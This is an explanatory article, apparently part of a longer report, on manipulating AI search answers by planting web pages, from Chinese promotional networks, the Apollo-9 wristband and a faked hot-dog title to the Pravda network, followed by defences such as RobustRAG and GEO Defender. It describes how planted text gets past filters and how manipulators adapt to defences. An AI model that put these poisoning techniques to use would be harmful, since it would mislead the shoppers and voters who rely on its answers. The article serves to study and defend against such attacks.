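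In a larger test, the team asked eight services about 14 clients with long-running campaigns and compared each client with the leading brand in its category. The services named the client in 52% of 334 answers and the category leader in 68%. With only 14 questions, the gap could be due to chance. Results also varied by category: the services named the client in at least 79% of answers in five categories, including exam preparation, but in no more than 17% in four others, including cat food.

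The 52% figure does not show that the articles worked, because some clients have genuine coverage elsewhere and the services might have named them anyway. Nobody knows how often the services would name these brands without retrieving the articles, which is P(mention given not retrieved) in the two-factor formula. The nine-question test has the same problem. Answers named the client 59% of the time when a cited page named it and 15% when none did, but a popular brand is likely to appear in both the pages and the answer without a vendor's help. To measure the effect, somebody would have to publish articles for some randomly chosen brands and not for others.

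Publishing more articles made no visible difference to how often a client was named. Among the 14 clients, the rank correlation between the number of articles and the naming rate was −0.26, indistinguishable from zero in so small a group. All 14 were heavy publishers, so the comparison might have missed a benefit from the first few articles. The team therefore examined 40 more clients, chosen to cover a wide range of volumes, and found a correlation of −0.002.

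This counts against the idea that each extra article adds to a score, as each extra link did in a Google bomb. It doesn't show that the articles are worthless, since every client in both tests had published something, and companies in difficult categories may buy more articles because they are struggling.

A specific claim is easier to trace than a general recommendation. The network published 1,185 articles naming a client's bicycle brand, and many of them described a traditional hierarchy of "one king and four queens" with the client as king. Wenxin repeated the hierarchy in two of three answers. The story also reached AI Overviews, which named an established rival as king and attributed the client's title to commercial promotion.

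The network has also promoted GEO vendors. When the team asked which GEO vendors were good, 21 of 25 answers included at least one that the network advertised.

### The Apollo-9 wristband

China's state broadcaster, CCTV, reported on this business on 15 March 2026, in its annual programme on consumer rights. According to China Media Project's *AI Poisoning* (2026), an industry insider bought GEO software on an ordinary shopping site and used it to invent a wristband called the Apollo-9, whose features included "quantum entanglement sensing". The software produced reviews by customers and experts who did not exist. Within hours a popular chatbot recommended the wristband, and three days later several chatbots did.

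Caixin Global's *How Gamed AI Answers Can Lead Investors Astray* (2026) puts the number of fake articles at just over ten. The Star's *When ‘poisoned’ AI chatbots recommend fake products to Chinese consumers* (2026) reports that a chatbot also recommended the wristband that week to users outside the studio who were shopping for one.

The Apollo-9 had to compete with real wristbands, which makes this result more impressive than one for an invented subject that nobody else has written about. Marketplace's *How easy is it to game AI search results?* (2026) mentions a similar case, in which a researcher got ChatGPT to recommend an invented deodorant over real ones. But television producers choose demonstrations that work, and Liu and colleagues' invented keyboard, which also had real competitors, rarely appeared in answers.

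The personal blog aritang reports that a Bilibili user repeated the trick with another invented product the day after the broadcast. It also says chatbots now describe the Apollo-9 as the fake product from the programme, because most of the material about it is now news coverage instead of the planted articles. Similarly, after Google's 2007 fix, searches for "miserable failure" returned pages about the Google bomb.

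The network that Tang and colleagues studied did not shrink after the CCTV broadcast, which had shown ranked lists as evidence, but the titles of its articles changed. Ranked lists fell from 50% of the network's main Bilibili articles in December 2025 to 18% in September 2026, while titles that asked a shopper's question rose from 14% to 22%. The bicycle brand kept using ranked lists until September. Then, within days, most of its new articles took other forms, chiefly "corrections" that called rankings or AI answers misleading and then gave the brand's "real" position. The team can't tell whether the vendor was hiding or the clients wanted something different.

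### A hot-dog champion

Thomas Germain, the BBC journalist behind the false hot-dog claim, got it into AI answers with a single web page. In February 2026 he published an article on his personal website, "The best tech journalists at eating hot dogs", in which he ranked himself first, citing a South Dakota championship he had invented. *Poisoning AI Training Data* (Schneier, 2026) quotes his account of the test. The article took him 20 minutes to write. Less than a day later, ChatGPT, the Gemini app and AI Overviews were repeating the claim, but Claude was not. Some answers noted that it might be a joke, so Germain added a line saying that the article was not satire, and for a while the answers seemed to treat the claim more seriously.

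The services must have found the page through a search. Companies do not retrain their models overnight, so training data can't be the explanation, despite the title of Schneier's post.

Germain also invented traffic police officers famous for hula-hooping. The host of a Scientific American podcast searched for them while interviewing Germain for the episode *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, and got an AI Overview praising Sergeant Danny Chen of Portland.

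These results seem to conflict with Liu and colleagues' experiment, in which no service cited any of the 40 posts on a self-hosted site. Competition explains part of the difference. The 40 posts were about travel destinations, which other pages also described, while Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out that there was little or no search interest in hot-dog-eating journalists. Germain's question also closely matched his title, and search engines had probably already indexed his site, which was also an advantage in Guerra and colleagues' tests. A personal site can therefore work well for the right question, but AI services may still not cite it.

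The hot-dog test succeeded and became a news story, and the coverage may have affected later AI answers. Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider tried to take the title with an article about a later contest in Paris, but the AI service still named Germain. He suspects that his own BBC article and a few blog posts helped him because they repeated the claim while saying that it was false. If he is right, this is a version of the feedback loop that Roytburg described after the glue answer. Coverage can also correct an answer. A reader of Schneier's blog asked Grok the same question within four hours of the post and received an accurate account of the hoax, which listed the blog among the outlets covering it.

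### A press release on hundreds of sites

A marketing consultant paid about US$80 to distribute a press release that described a book called *Get Found* as "bestselling". The Tyee reports that hundreds of sites carried it, including those of the Associated Press, Yahoo and Canada's Globe and Mail. When Edward Sturm, another search consultant, looked for "bestselling SEO books", AI Overviews recommended *Get Found* and cited the press releases.

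This has more in common with a Google bomb than the hot-dog article does, because the label appeared on many sites, some with excellent reputations. But the sites all published one author's text, so nobody had to persuade them to agree. The example also comes from a single search by a man who makes videos about such techniques. It can't show whether hundreds of copies were necessary or one copy on a major news site would have been enough.

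### The Pravda network

The best-known political case involves a group of pro-Kremlin websites called Pravda, Russian for "truth". The group published about 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to the American Sunlight Project, cited in Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). In *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) reported that ten chatbots tested by NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, repeated false claims from the network 33% of the time. They concluded that the network was targeting chatbots instead of human readers, which others have called "LLM grooming".

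Alyukov and colleagues got a much lower figure a few weeks later. On 22 April 2025 they asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok each of 13 questions four times from Manchester and four times from Bern, and collected 416 answers. Of these, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site.

Gemini gave about two-thirds of the answers that supported false claims, while nearly all the citations of Pravda came from Copilot. Only four answers used a Pravda page to support a false claim. Most of the other answers that cited Pravda warned readers about the claim, though about a third treated the Pravda page as one side of "conflicting reports", which might satisfy a propagandist who only wants to create doubt.

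The choice of questions probably explains much of the gap between 33% and 5%. Alyukov and colleagues took five questions from NewsGuard, wrote five about details that only Pravda had covered, and added three about claims that major news outlets had already debunked. Of the 34 Pravda citations, 14 came from the first group, 20 from the second, and none from the third. This pattern is the team's main evidence for blaming gaps in coverage rather than grooming.

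They also criticised NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions and for mixing repeated claims with claims that chatbots had flagged as false. The second criticism seems to conflict with The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*, which lists 33.5% of answers as repeating a claim, 48.2% as debunking it and 18.2% as inconclusive. Chatbots may also have changed since then. In an informal retest published by UTS (2025), an Australian university, ChatGPT and Copilot dismissed as false two of the claims NewsGuard had tested.

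An audit by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group that studies extremism and disinformation, used broader questions about the war in Ukraine. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) reports that 18% of 300 answers in five languages cited sources connected to the Russian state, but only two links led to Pravda sites. The rate was 11% for neutral questions and 24% for questions that demanded material for a pro-Russian view. These rates do not show how many answers endorsed what the sources said. They suggest that, on well-covered subjects, Pravda's millions of articles had very little effect, and that Russian state messages more often came through established outlets such as RT.

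Grooming and scarce coverage are compatible explanations, at least for pages that a chatbot finds through search. A network that publishes on enough obscure subjects will sometimes have the only page that answers a question. Ridl, a site about Russian politics, reconciles the two sets of findings this way, and *AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025) also describes propaganda as exploiting gaps in online information. On this view, publishing more articles helps the network by covering more questions, not by making any one claim more convincing. It remains unproven that the flood of articles has changed what models learn in training.

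The practical risk then depends on how many people ask such questions. Alyukov and colleagues think few do, but they tested known false claims and had no records of real users' questions.

### Praise for a steakhouse

Perhaps the closest imitation of a Google bomb came from Londoners on Reddit. In October 2024, tired of influencers and tourists crowding their favourite places to eat, they began recommending Angus Steakhouse, an unfashionable restaurant chain, with exaggerated enthusiasm. As in 2003, many people joined in for fun, used similar words and chose a target that had not asked for the attention.

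Ars Technica reported at the time that the joke praise was appearing in Google's ordinary search results but not in AI Overviews. So the campaign is good evidence that people will still cooperate on this kind of prank, but not that it changed an AI answer. The campaign also differed from a Google bomb because the Redditors wrote their praise on pages that a model could read.

### Motive and cost

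| Case | Motive | Material published | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Miserable failure" | Political mockery | Links from perhaps a few hundred sites | Volunteers' time |
| Chinese GEO network | Clients' sales | 466,357 articles (inferred) | Similar services cost $520 to $4,765 for three months |
| Apollo-9 | Television exposé | Just over ten articles | One software purchase |
| Hot-dog champion | Journalism | One article | 20 minutes |
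| *Get Found* | Book sales | One press release on hundreds of sites | About $80 |
| Pravda network | Propaganda | About 3.6 million articles in 2024 | Unknown |
| Angus Steakhouse | A joke at tourists' expense | Reddit posts and comments | Volunteers' time |

The usual motive is now profit rather than mockery. One vendor told CCTV that it had served more than 200 clients in a year and guaranteed a place in the top three on any AI platform, according to China Media Project. Caixin Global describes services sold to listed companies for about 50,000 yuan (roughly $7,000) a quarter. Vendors promise that 80–90% of investors who ask an AI about a company's earnings will see the version the company prefers. Tang and colleagues found that some clients appeared in nearly every answer and others in almost none, which gives good reason to doubt such guarantees.

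Unlike Google bombers, whose joke depended on people noticing, a company that pays for a recommendation would rather its customers did not know.

### Who can see it?

Anyone who heard about a Google bomb could repeat the search and see the result. AI answers are harder to check because they change. When Tang and colleagues asked a service the same question three times, the three answers were consistent in naming or omitting the client in only about 70% of cases.

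If a manipulated claim appears in a share r of answers, the chance of seeing it at least once in n attempts is

1 − (1 − r)^n

The imaginary Tarn 2 kettle appeared in 10% of answers. Someone who asked five times would have a 41% chance of seeing it at least once, and would need to ask 29 times to have a 95% chance. A company could reach thousands of customers while a journalist who tried a few times found nothing.

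Alyukov and colleagues measured the variation directly by comparing two sets of each chatbot's answers to the same questions. Gemini's two sets differed 17% of the time on whether an answer supported a false claim, compared with 3–4% for the other chatbots. The others appear more consistent partly because they hardly ever supported a false claim, while Gemini did so in 13.5% of its answers. If Gemini's answers supporting false claims had been randomly distributed, the two sets would have differed about 23% of the time, so chance played a large part in which users would have received a false answer.

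An AI answer also doesn't show what was left out. Google's results for "miserable failure" listed the biography above pages that used the phrase, so a searcher could see that something was odd. A shopper who reads that a bicycle brand is "king" can't see the pages that the service retrieved but didn't use, and may not know whether the cited pages all came from one vendor.

AI search answers usually link to their sources, but few people open them. The Pew Research Center studied the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025 and found that they clicked a link inside Google's AI summary on 1% of visits to pages that had one. They clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary. The summaries may not have caused all of that difference, since they may appear mostly for questions that need less reading.

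Opening a source may not help much either. Germain told Scientific American that the information in an answer is sometimes missing from the page it links to. A reader who opens one of the network's articles will often find what looks like a product comparison from a small news outlet. To spot the coordination, the reader would have to search for the same title on other accounts, which is roughly how Tang and colleagues found it.

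## Defences against manipulated pages in AI answers

A shopper can't easily tell when one vendor wrote several of an answer's sources, so preventing manipulation is mainly the job of search companies, publishing platforms and regulators.

### Google's policy on AI answers

On 15 May 2026 Google expanded the definition of spam in its rules for websites. The old definition, which Search Engine Land printed beside the new one, covered techniques that deceive users or manipulate Google's systems "into ranking content highly". The new definition also covers "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search".

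Google called this a clarification, and its *Latest documentation updates* (2026) says the aim was to make clear that the policies apply to all of Google Search. *Google's AI Search Can Be Tricked by Fake Web Pages* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Google said it already enforced these rules. But the new wording clearly covers a case that the old wording arguably missed, in which someone adds an invented restaurant to a popular Reddit thread so that an AI answer will repeat the name. This doesn't require the thread to rank any higher.

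Under Google's current policies, a Google bomb would probably count as link spam, which Google defines as creating links primarily to manipulate rankings. Google may lower a violating site in its results or remove it, but these penalties fit a Google bomb badly because the White House had done nothing wrong when its page was bombed. A Reddit thread with one planted comment raises the same problem. Google lists spammy forum posts as a violation but notes that site owners are often unaware of them.

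Manipulators also want to publish on established sites partly because Google generally presumes that a new page matches the quality of the other pages on its domain. A separate policy forbids placing third-party material on a site mainly to exploit the site's ranking, but Google's examples of acceptable hosting include forums, comment sections and press release services. If the press release for *Get Found* had contained links with optimised anchor text, it would have matched one of Google's examples of link spam. A dubious bestseller claim without links doesn't match any example as closely.

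Google's list of spam practices has no category for "inauthentic mentions", although PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026) includes them among the practices that Google now prohibits in AI answers. PPC Land quotes a sentence saying that seeking such mentions "isn't as helpful as it might seem", which is closer to advice than to a ban. The sentence may come from the guide to optimising for AI features that Google (2026) released with the policy change. The guide includes a section on misconceptions about GEO.

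Enforcement may take much longer than writing the rule. In May 2025, a year before the change, search consultants complained that AI Overviews cited articles in which companies ranked themselves first. One of them, Lily Ray, compared the guidance on mentions to Penguin, Google's campaign against bought links. Google began a spam update in June 2026, but Search Engine Journal's *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard* notes that the company has not disclosed how it will detect manipulated AI answers. Google has also labelled some Reddit material in AI Overviews to give context, which could restore some of the clues that the glue answer left out.

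### China's rules on hidden advertising

Chinese regulators can act without proving that an article is false or that its author meant to influence an AI. China's Advertising Law requires advertising to be identifiable, and a 2024 enforcement guide applies this requirement to online articles that promote products without an advertising label. As Tang and colleagues read the rule, an unlabelled promotional article is covert advertising even if it is accurate.

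After CCTV's report on the Apollo-9 wristband, the Cyberspace Administration of China began a campaign against the misuse of AI. A bulletin from the campaign's second phase called malicious GEO marketing a form of data poisoning. According to Tang and colleagues, the authorities have acted against individual vendors and articles, which leaves most of a large network in place; 188 accounts published articles about the bicycle brand alone.

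An advertising rule also can't cover the Londoners who praised Angus Steakhouse, since nobody paid them. When a vendor does label an article, the label protects users of AI search only if the service ignores the article or shows them the label.

### Leaving out pages that anyone can edit

The bluntest technical defence is to ignore all user-generated content. Zhang and colleagues tried this on Co-STORM, one of the research agents they had manipulated through simulated Reddit comments. They blocked eight domains, so that text planted there could no longer reach the model, and reran all 176 questions. The agent didn't look for replacements, so it retrieved 10.2 pages per question, down from 12.5.

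According to the paper's abstract, blocking lowers the quality of the reports, but the measured loss was tiny. The average score from a grading model fell from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5, and a measure of source variety fell from 0.604 to 0.585. The team warns that these scores mostly reflect how well the underlying model writes and may miss the loss of first-hand experience. Somebody trying to cancel an Xfinity contract, for example, may learn more from a customer who has done it than from Comcast's website. The scores therefore don't prove that blocking does little harm to the reports.

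A blocklist also blocks only the sites listed on it. It would not have stopped Germain, who published his hot-dog article on his own website, or the Chinese network's articles once news portals had copied them.

### Looking for suspicious text

A service could instead keep the forums and use a language model to check whether each retrieved text looks manipulative. Zhang and colleagues calculated that this would add 7–11% to the number of model calls if the service screened only user-generated content, and 33–61% if it screened everything. They give no figure for how many planted comments it would catch.

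A cheaper test measures perplexity, or how surprising a language model finds a text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × sum of log p(each word given the words before it))

Here n is the number of words. If the model gives every word a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20. Early corpus poisoning methods produced garbled passages whose very high perplexity made them easy to filter out.

Filtering out the strangest text would not catch promotional comments. Zhang and colleagues compared 300 forum extracts containing planted text with 300 ordinary ones of similar length, and the planted text was less surprising, so the filter would discard real people's comments and keep the advertisements. Reversing the filter would not help much, because the best of the three tests, given one extract of each kind, would identify the planted one 67.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

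*Towards Unsupervised Adversarial Document Detection in Retrieval Augmented Generation Systems* (Levi, 2026) tests whether false text can be detected by its effect on the model. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, summarised several sets of five genuine passages, then sets in which false passages from PoisonedRAG had replaced some of the genuine ones. Software compared the summaries' embeddings, the model's uncertainty and its internal activity, and flagged anything unusual. It flagged 2,010 of the 2,496 manipulated sets, or about 80%, without knowing which question the manipulator had targeted.

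That result is promising, but Levi has not yet properly measured how often the method flags genuine passages. This matters because most searches involve no manipulation. Suppose one set of passages in every 1,000 is manipulated, and a detector catches 80% of manipulated sets but wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. In 10,000 searches, it would catch 8 of the 10 manipulated sets and raise about 500 false alarms. Levi's method also needs passages known to be genuine for comparison, and a search service can't be sure it has any.

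Finally, a service could check the finished answer for manipulation. Zhang and colleagues compared each manipulated report with a clean report on the same question. The average similarity for Co-STORM was 0.857, higher than the 0.723 between clean reports on different questions about the same subject. Comparing two clean reports on the same question would have been a fairer baseline. Even so, manipulation would be hard to detect this way, because one added restaurant changes very little of a long report and a live service would have no guaranteed clean version to compare it with.

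### Answering from each page separately

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang et al., 2024) describes a method called RobustRAG. Because some retrieved passages may be false, the method limits how much each one can affect the answer. The model first answers the question from each passage separately. In one version, software then extracts keywords from these answers and drops any that appear in fewer answers than a set threshold. The model writes the final answer from the keywords that remain.

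Suppose someone asks which kettle is fastest, and a service retrieves five pages that all name the Moor 5, an imaginary rival of the Tarn 2. The threshold is three answers. The table shows what happens as the maker of the Tarn 2 replaces some of those pages with its own.

| Planted pages | Answers naming the Moor 5 | Answers naming the Tarn 2 | Keyword that survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | Moor 5 |
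| 1 | 4 | 1 | Moor 5 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | Moor 5 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | Tarn 2 |

If c passages originally support the right answer and a manipulator can replace up to m of them, a threshold of t keeps the right keyword and excludes the false one as long as

m < t ≤ c − m

With c = 5 and t = 3, the method tolerates two planted pages. If only four pages had named the Moor 5, it would be guaranteed to tolerate only one. The guarantee holds whatever the planted pages contain, even instructions to the model, because each page can affect only one of the five answers.

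This would be a large improvement for the PoisonedRAG questions, where a single false passage among five succeeded about half the time. But the method requires a strict majority, so three planted pages would always determine the answer. It also assumes that genuine pages agree. If five reviewers each prefer a different kettle, no kettle reaches the threshold. When only one page answers the question, as with the hot-dog championship, the service must decline to answer or rely on that page.

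Answering from five passages also takes six model calls, one for each passage and one to write the answer, and the model can't easily combine facts from different pages.

*ReliabilityRAG* (2025) uses search rank. Software identifies which pages contradict each other, then looks for the largest group of pages that do not, favouring higher-ranked ones. If the first two results name the Moor 5, the next two name the Tarn 2 and the fifth is irrelevant, a simple count is tied, but ReliabilityRAG would keep the first two.

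The method's guarantee also holds only if the number of planted pages stays within a limit and the software recognises contradictions correctly. Checking every possible group is practical for five pages, which form 32 groups, but 20 pages form more than a million. For longer lists, the method repeatedly samples a few pages, favouring those with high ranks, and combines the resulting answers, but the guarantees are then weaker.

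Using search rank helps protect AI search from manipulation, because links help determine which pages rank highly. A manipulator would have to get past a search engine's spam defences as well as influence the model's answer. But a comment on a popular Reddit thread benefits from the thread's rank. A recommendation for the invented restaurant Sol Azteca would also not contradict other pages, because a page can recommend one more restaurant without denying that the others are good.

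### Finding the campaign behind the pages

A vendor that controls three of the five retrieved pages defeats RobustRAG's majority rule. If the service knew that one vendor had written all three, it could count them as one source, and the Tarn 2 would have one vote to the Moor 5's two. Tang and colleagues recommend this kind of adjustment. They want AI services to merge near-identical titles and copies before writing an answer, and to consider the publishing account's history as well as the host's reputation.

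They argue that checking individual articles is not enough, because an answer can report its sources faithfully even when a vendor planted them. The accounts that publish the articles are more revealing. Of the network's main Bilibili accounts, 68% published a paid article as their first post, and the team found none that had posted ordinary material for a year before turning to promotion. A group of 116 high-volume accounts, under 6% of those studied, published 27.5% of the promotional articles.

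An AI search service can look for copied titles and synchronised posting, much as Google could look for repeated links. It can then discount the manipulated pages without deleting them, as Google apparently discounted the bombers' links.

A single comment planted on a trusted page leaves no such pattern, because it has no copies and its author needs no partners. Unlike the Bush biography, a false page about the Tarn 2 does not contradict its own label. The closest equivalent to discounting a link would be to ignore the comment and keep the rest of the thread. None of the agents that Zhang and colleagues tested filtered text within a page this way.

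Coordination doesn't prove manipulation. Tang and colleagues identified the network with a rule that also matched 51 genuine news outlets that carried sponsored articles, and the team then excluded those outlets. Newspapers that print the same agency report on the same day also share titles and timing.

Baidu is better placed than some companies to look for manipulation campaigns because it runs both the AI assistant Wenxin and the publishing platform Baijiahao. It could compare Baijiahao account records with the sources in its AI answers. A service that finds only copies of an article on outside sites doesn't have the history of the account that first posted it.

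### Optimisation without false claims

In September 2026 Li and colleagues published a defence called GEO Defender. It deals with pages that somebody has rewritten so that language models prefer them, which fact-checking can't catch because the facts stay the same.

The first part of the defence is a reranker that learns to lower such pages. Its training examples contain the original page, a rewritten version and another relevant page. The software converts the ranking scores for a question into shares that add up to 1, then calculates how training has changed each page's share:

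adjustment = log(share after training / share before training)

If a rewritten page's share falls from 0.30 to 0.10, its adjustment is ln(0.10/0.30) ≈ −1.1. Training pushes the rewritten page's adjustment below those of the original and the other relevant page. It also keeps those two close together, so that the reranker doesn't favour one unmanipulated page over the other.

The second part is a set of written guidelines for the model that writes the answer. Another model compares successful and failed defences, then adds, revises or removes guidelines. The answering model needs no retraining, so a service can use the method with a commercial model it doesn't control.

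The team built both parts from 36 examples and tested them on 616 cases. The cases covered seven GEO methods, four of which were not in the training examples. Each case had nine ordinary pages and one rewritten page, and the reranker passed five of the ten to the model. The table gives averages for five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The last column compares the use of ordinary pages with their use when no page had been rewritten.

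| Defence | Answers using the rewritten page | Use of ordinary pages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 87.8% |
| Perplexity filter | 50.0% | 87.7% |
| Fixed warning to the model | 47.0% | 83.3% |
| GEO Defender | 6.2% | 94.1% |

With GPT-5.5, the reranker alone reduced use of the rewritten page from 45.5% to 10.1%. The guidelines alone were nearly as effective, but they also made the model less likely to use ordinary pages. Together, the reranker and guidelines reduced use of the rewritten page to 5.0%.

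The reduction is impressive, but it is not clear how much of it is a reduction in harm. Half of the ten pages reached the model, so even an ordinary page would often have become a source. The table doesn't show how often answers used the original versions of the rewritten pages. GEO Defender kept nearly all of the rewritten pages out of the answers, even though they were as accurate as the originals. An honest site owner who used the same rewriting tool to make a page clearer could also have it excluded. Li and colleagues accept that optimisation and manipulation differ in intent rather than in mechanism, and the reranker can't detect intent.

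Xu, Guo and Xiong (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Generative Engine*, show mathematically why this overlap weakens a defence. In their model, a platform chooses how strongly to penalise signs of manipulation. In simplified notation, the best penalty is

penalty = max(0, (B − K × ρ) / S)

B is the benefit of a small penalty in reducing manipulated citations, and ρ is the correlation between a page's quality and its signs of manipulation. K reflects the harm of penalising good pages by mistake, and S limits how strong the penalty should be. With B = 0.6 and both K and S equal to 1, the best penalty is 0.5 when ρ is 0.1, 0.2 when ρ is 0.4, and zero once ρ reaches 0.6. The formula is an approximation for small penalties, but the problem it describes is real, because statistics and clear headings can be signs of either a GEO tool or a careful author.

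### How manipulators adapt

GEO Defender's tests used rewritten pages that did not change in response to the defence. Xu and colleagues simulated a manipulator who could respond. Over five rounds, a GEO tool rewrote shopping pages after seeing the platform's current defence, and the platform updated a warning to its model. The defence soon became less effective. The rewrites began as mild edits but accumulated invented details and unsupported claims, and the answers became less useful than they would have been without manipulation.

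Xu and colleagues therefore propose rewarding good changes as well as penalising bad ones. Their method gives a rewritten page credit, up to a limit, for each checkable fact it makes more prominent, if the original page supports that fact. For a pair of earbuds, an eight-hour battery life would count, unlike a claim such as "industry-leading". The method scored an average of 12.1 percentage points higher than the best alternative on a combined measure of protection and usefulness.

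However, it checks a page against its earlier version, not against the facts. If the first version of the Tarn 2 page contained an invented boiling time, a rewrite that displayed the figure more prominently would earn credit. It also can't check a new page, which has no earlier version.

The Chinese GEO network's move away from ranked lists is evidence that manipulators adapt outside simulations. Tang and colleagues examined 135 Bilibili accounts that had published at least 20 promotional articles both before and after the CCTV broadcast. Ranked lists fell from 54% of these accounts' articles to 40%. Although 60% of the accounts reduced their share of ranked lists, the median account changed little.

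The bicycle brand's sudden switch in September 2026 roughly coincided with a bulletin from the regulator's campaign, though the team can't show that one caused the other. A filter for ranked lists would have missed 71 of the brand's 80 new articles. Account records would have been more useful, because 16 of the 27 accounts that published the new forms of article had posted ranked lists for the brand in August. But such records go out of date quickly, as only four of the 27 had posted for the brand before March.
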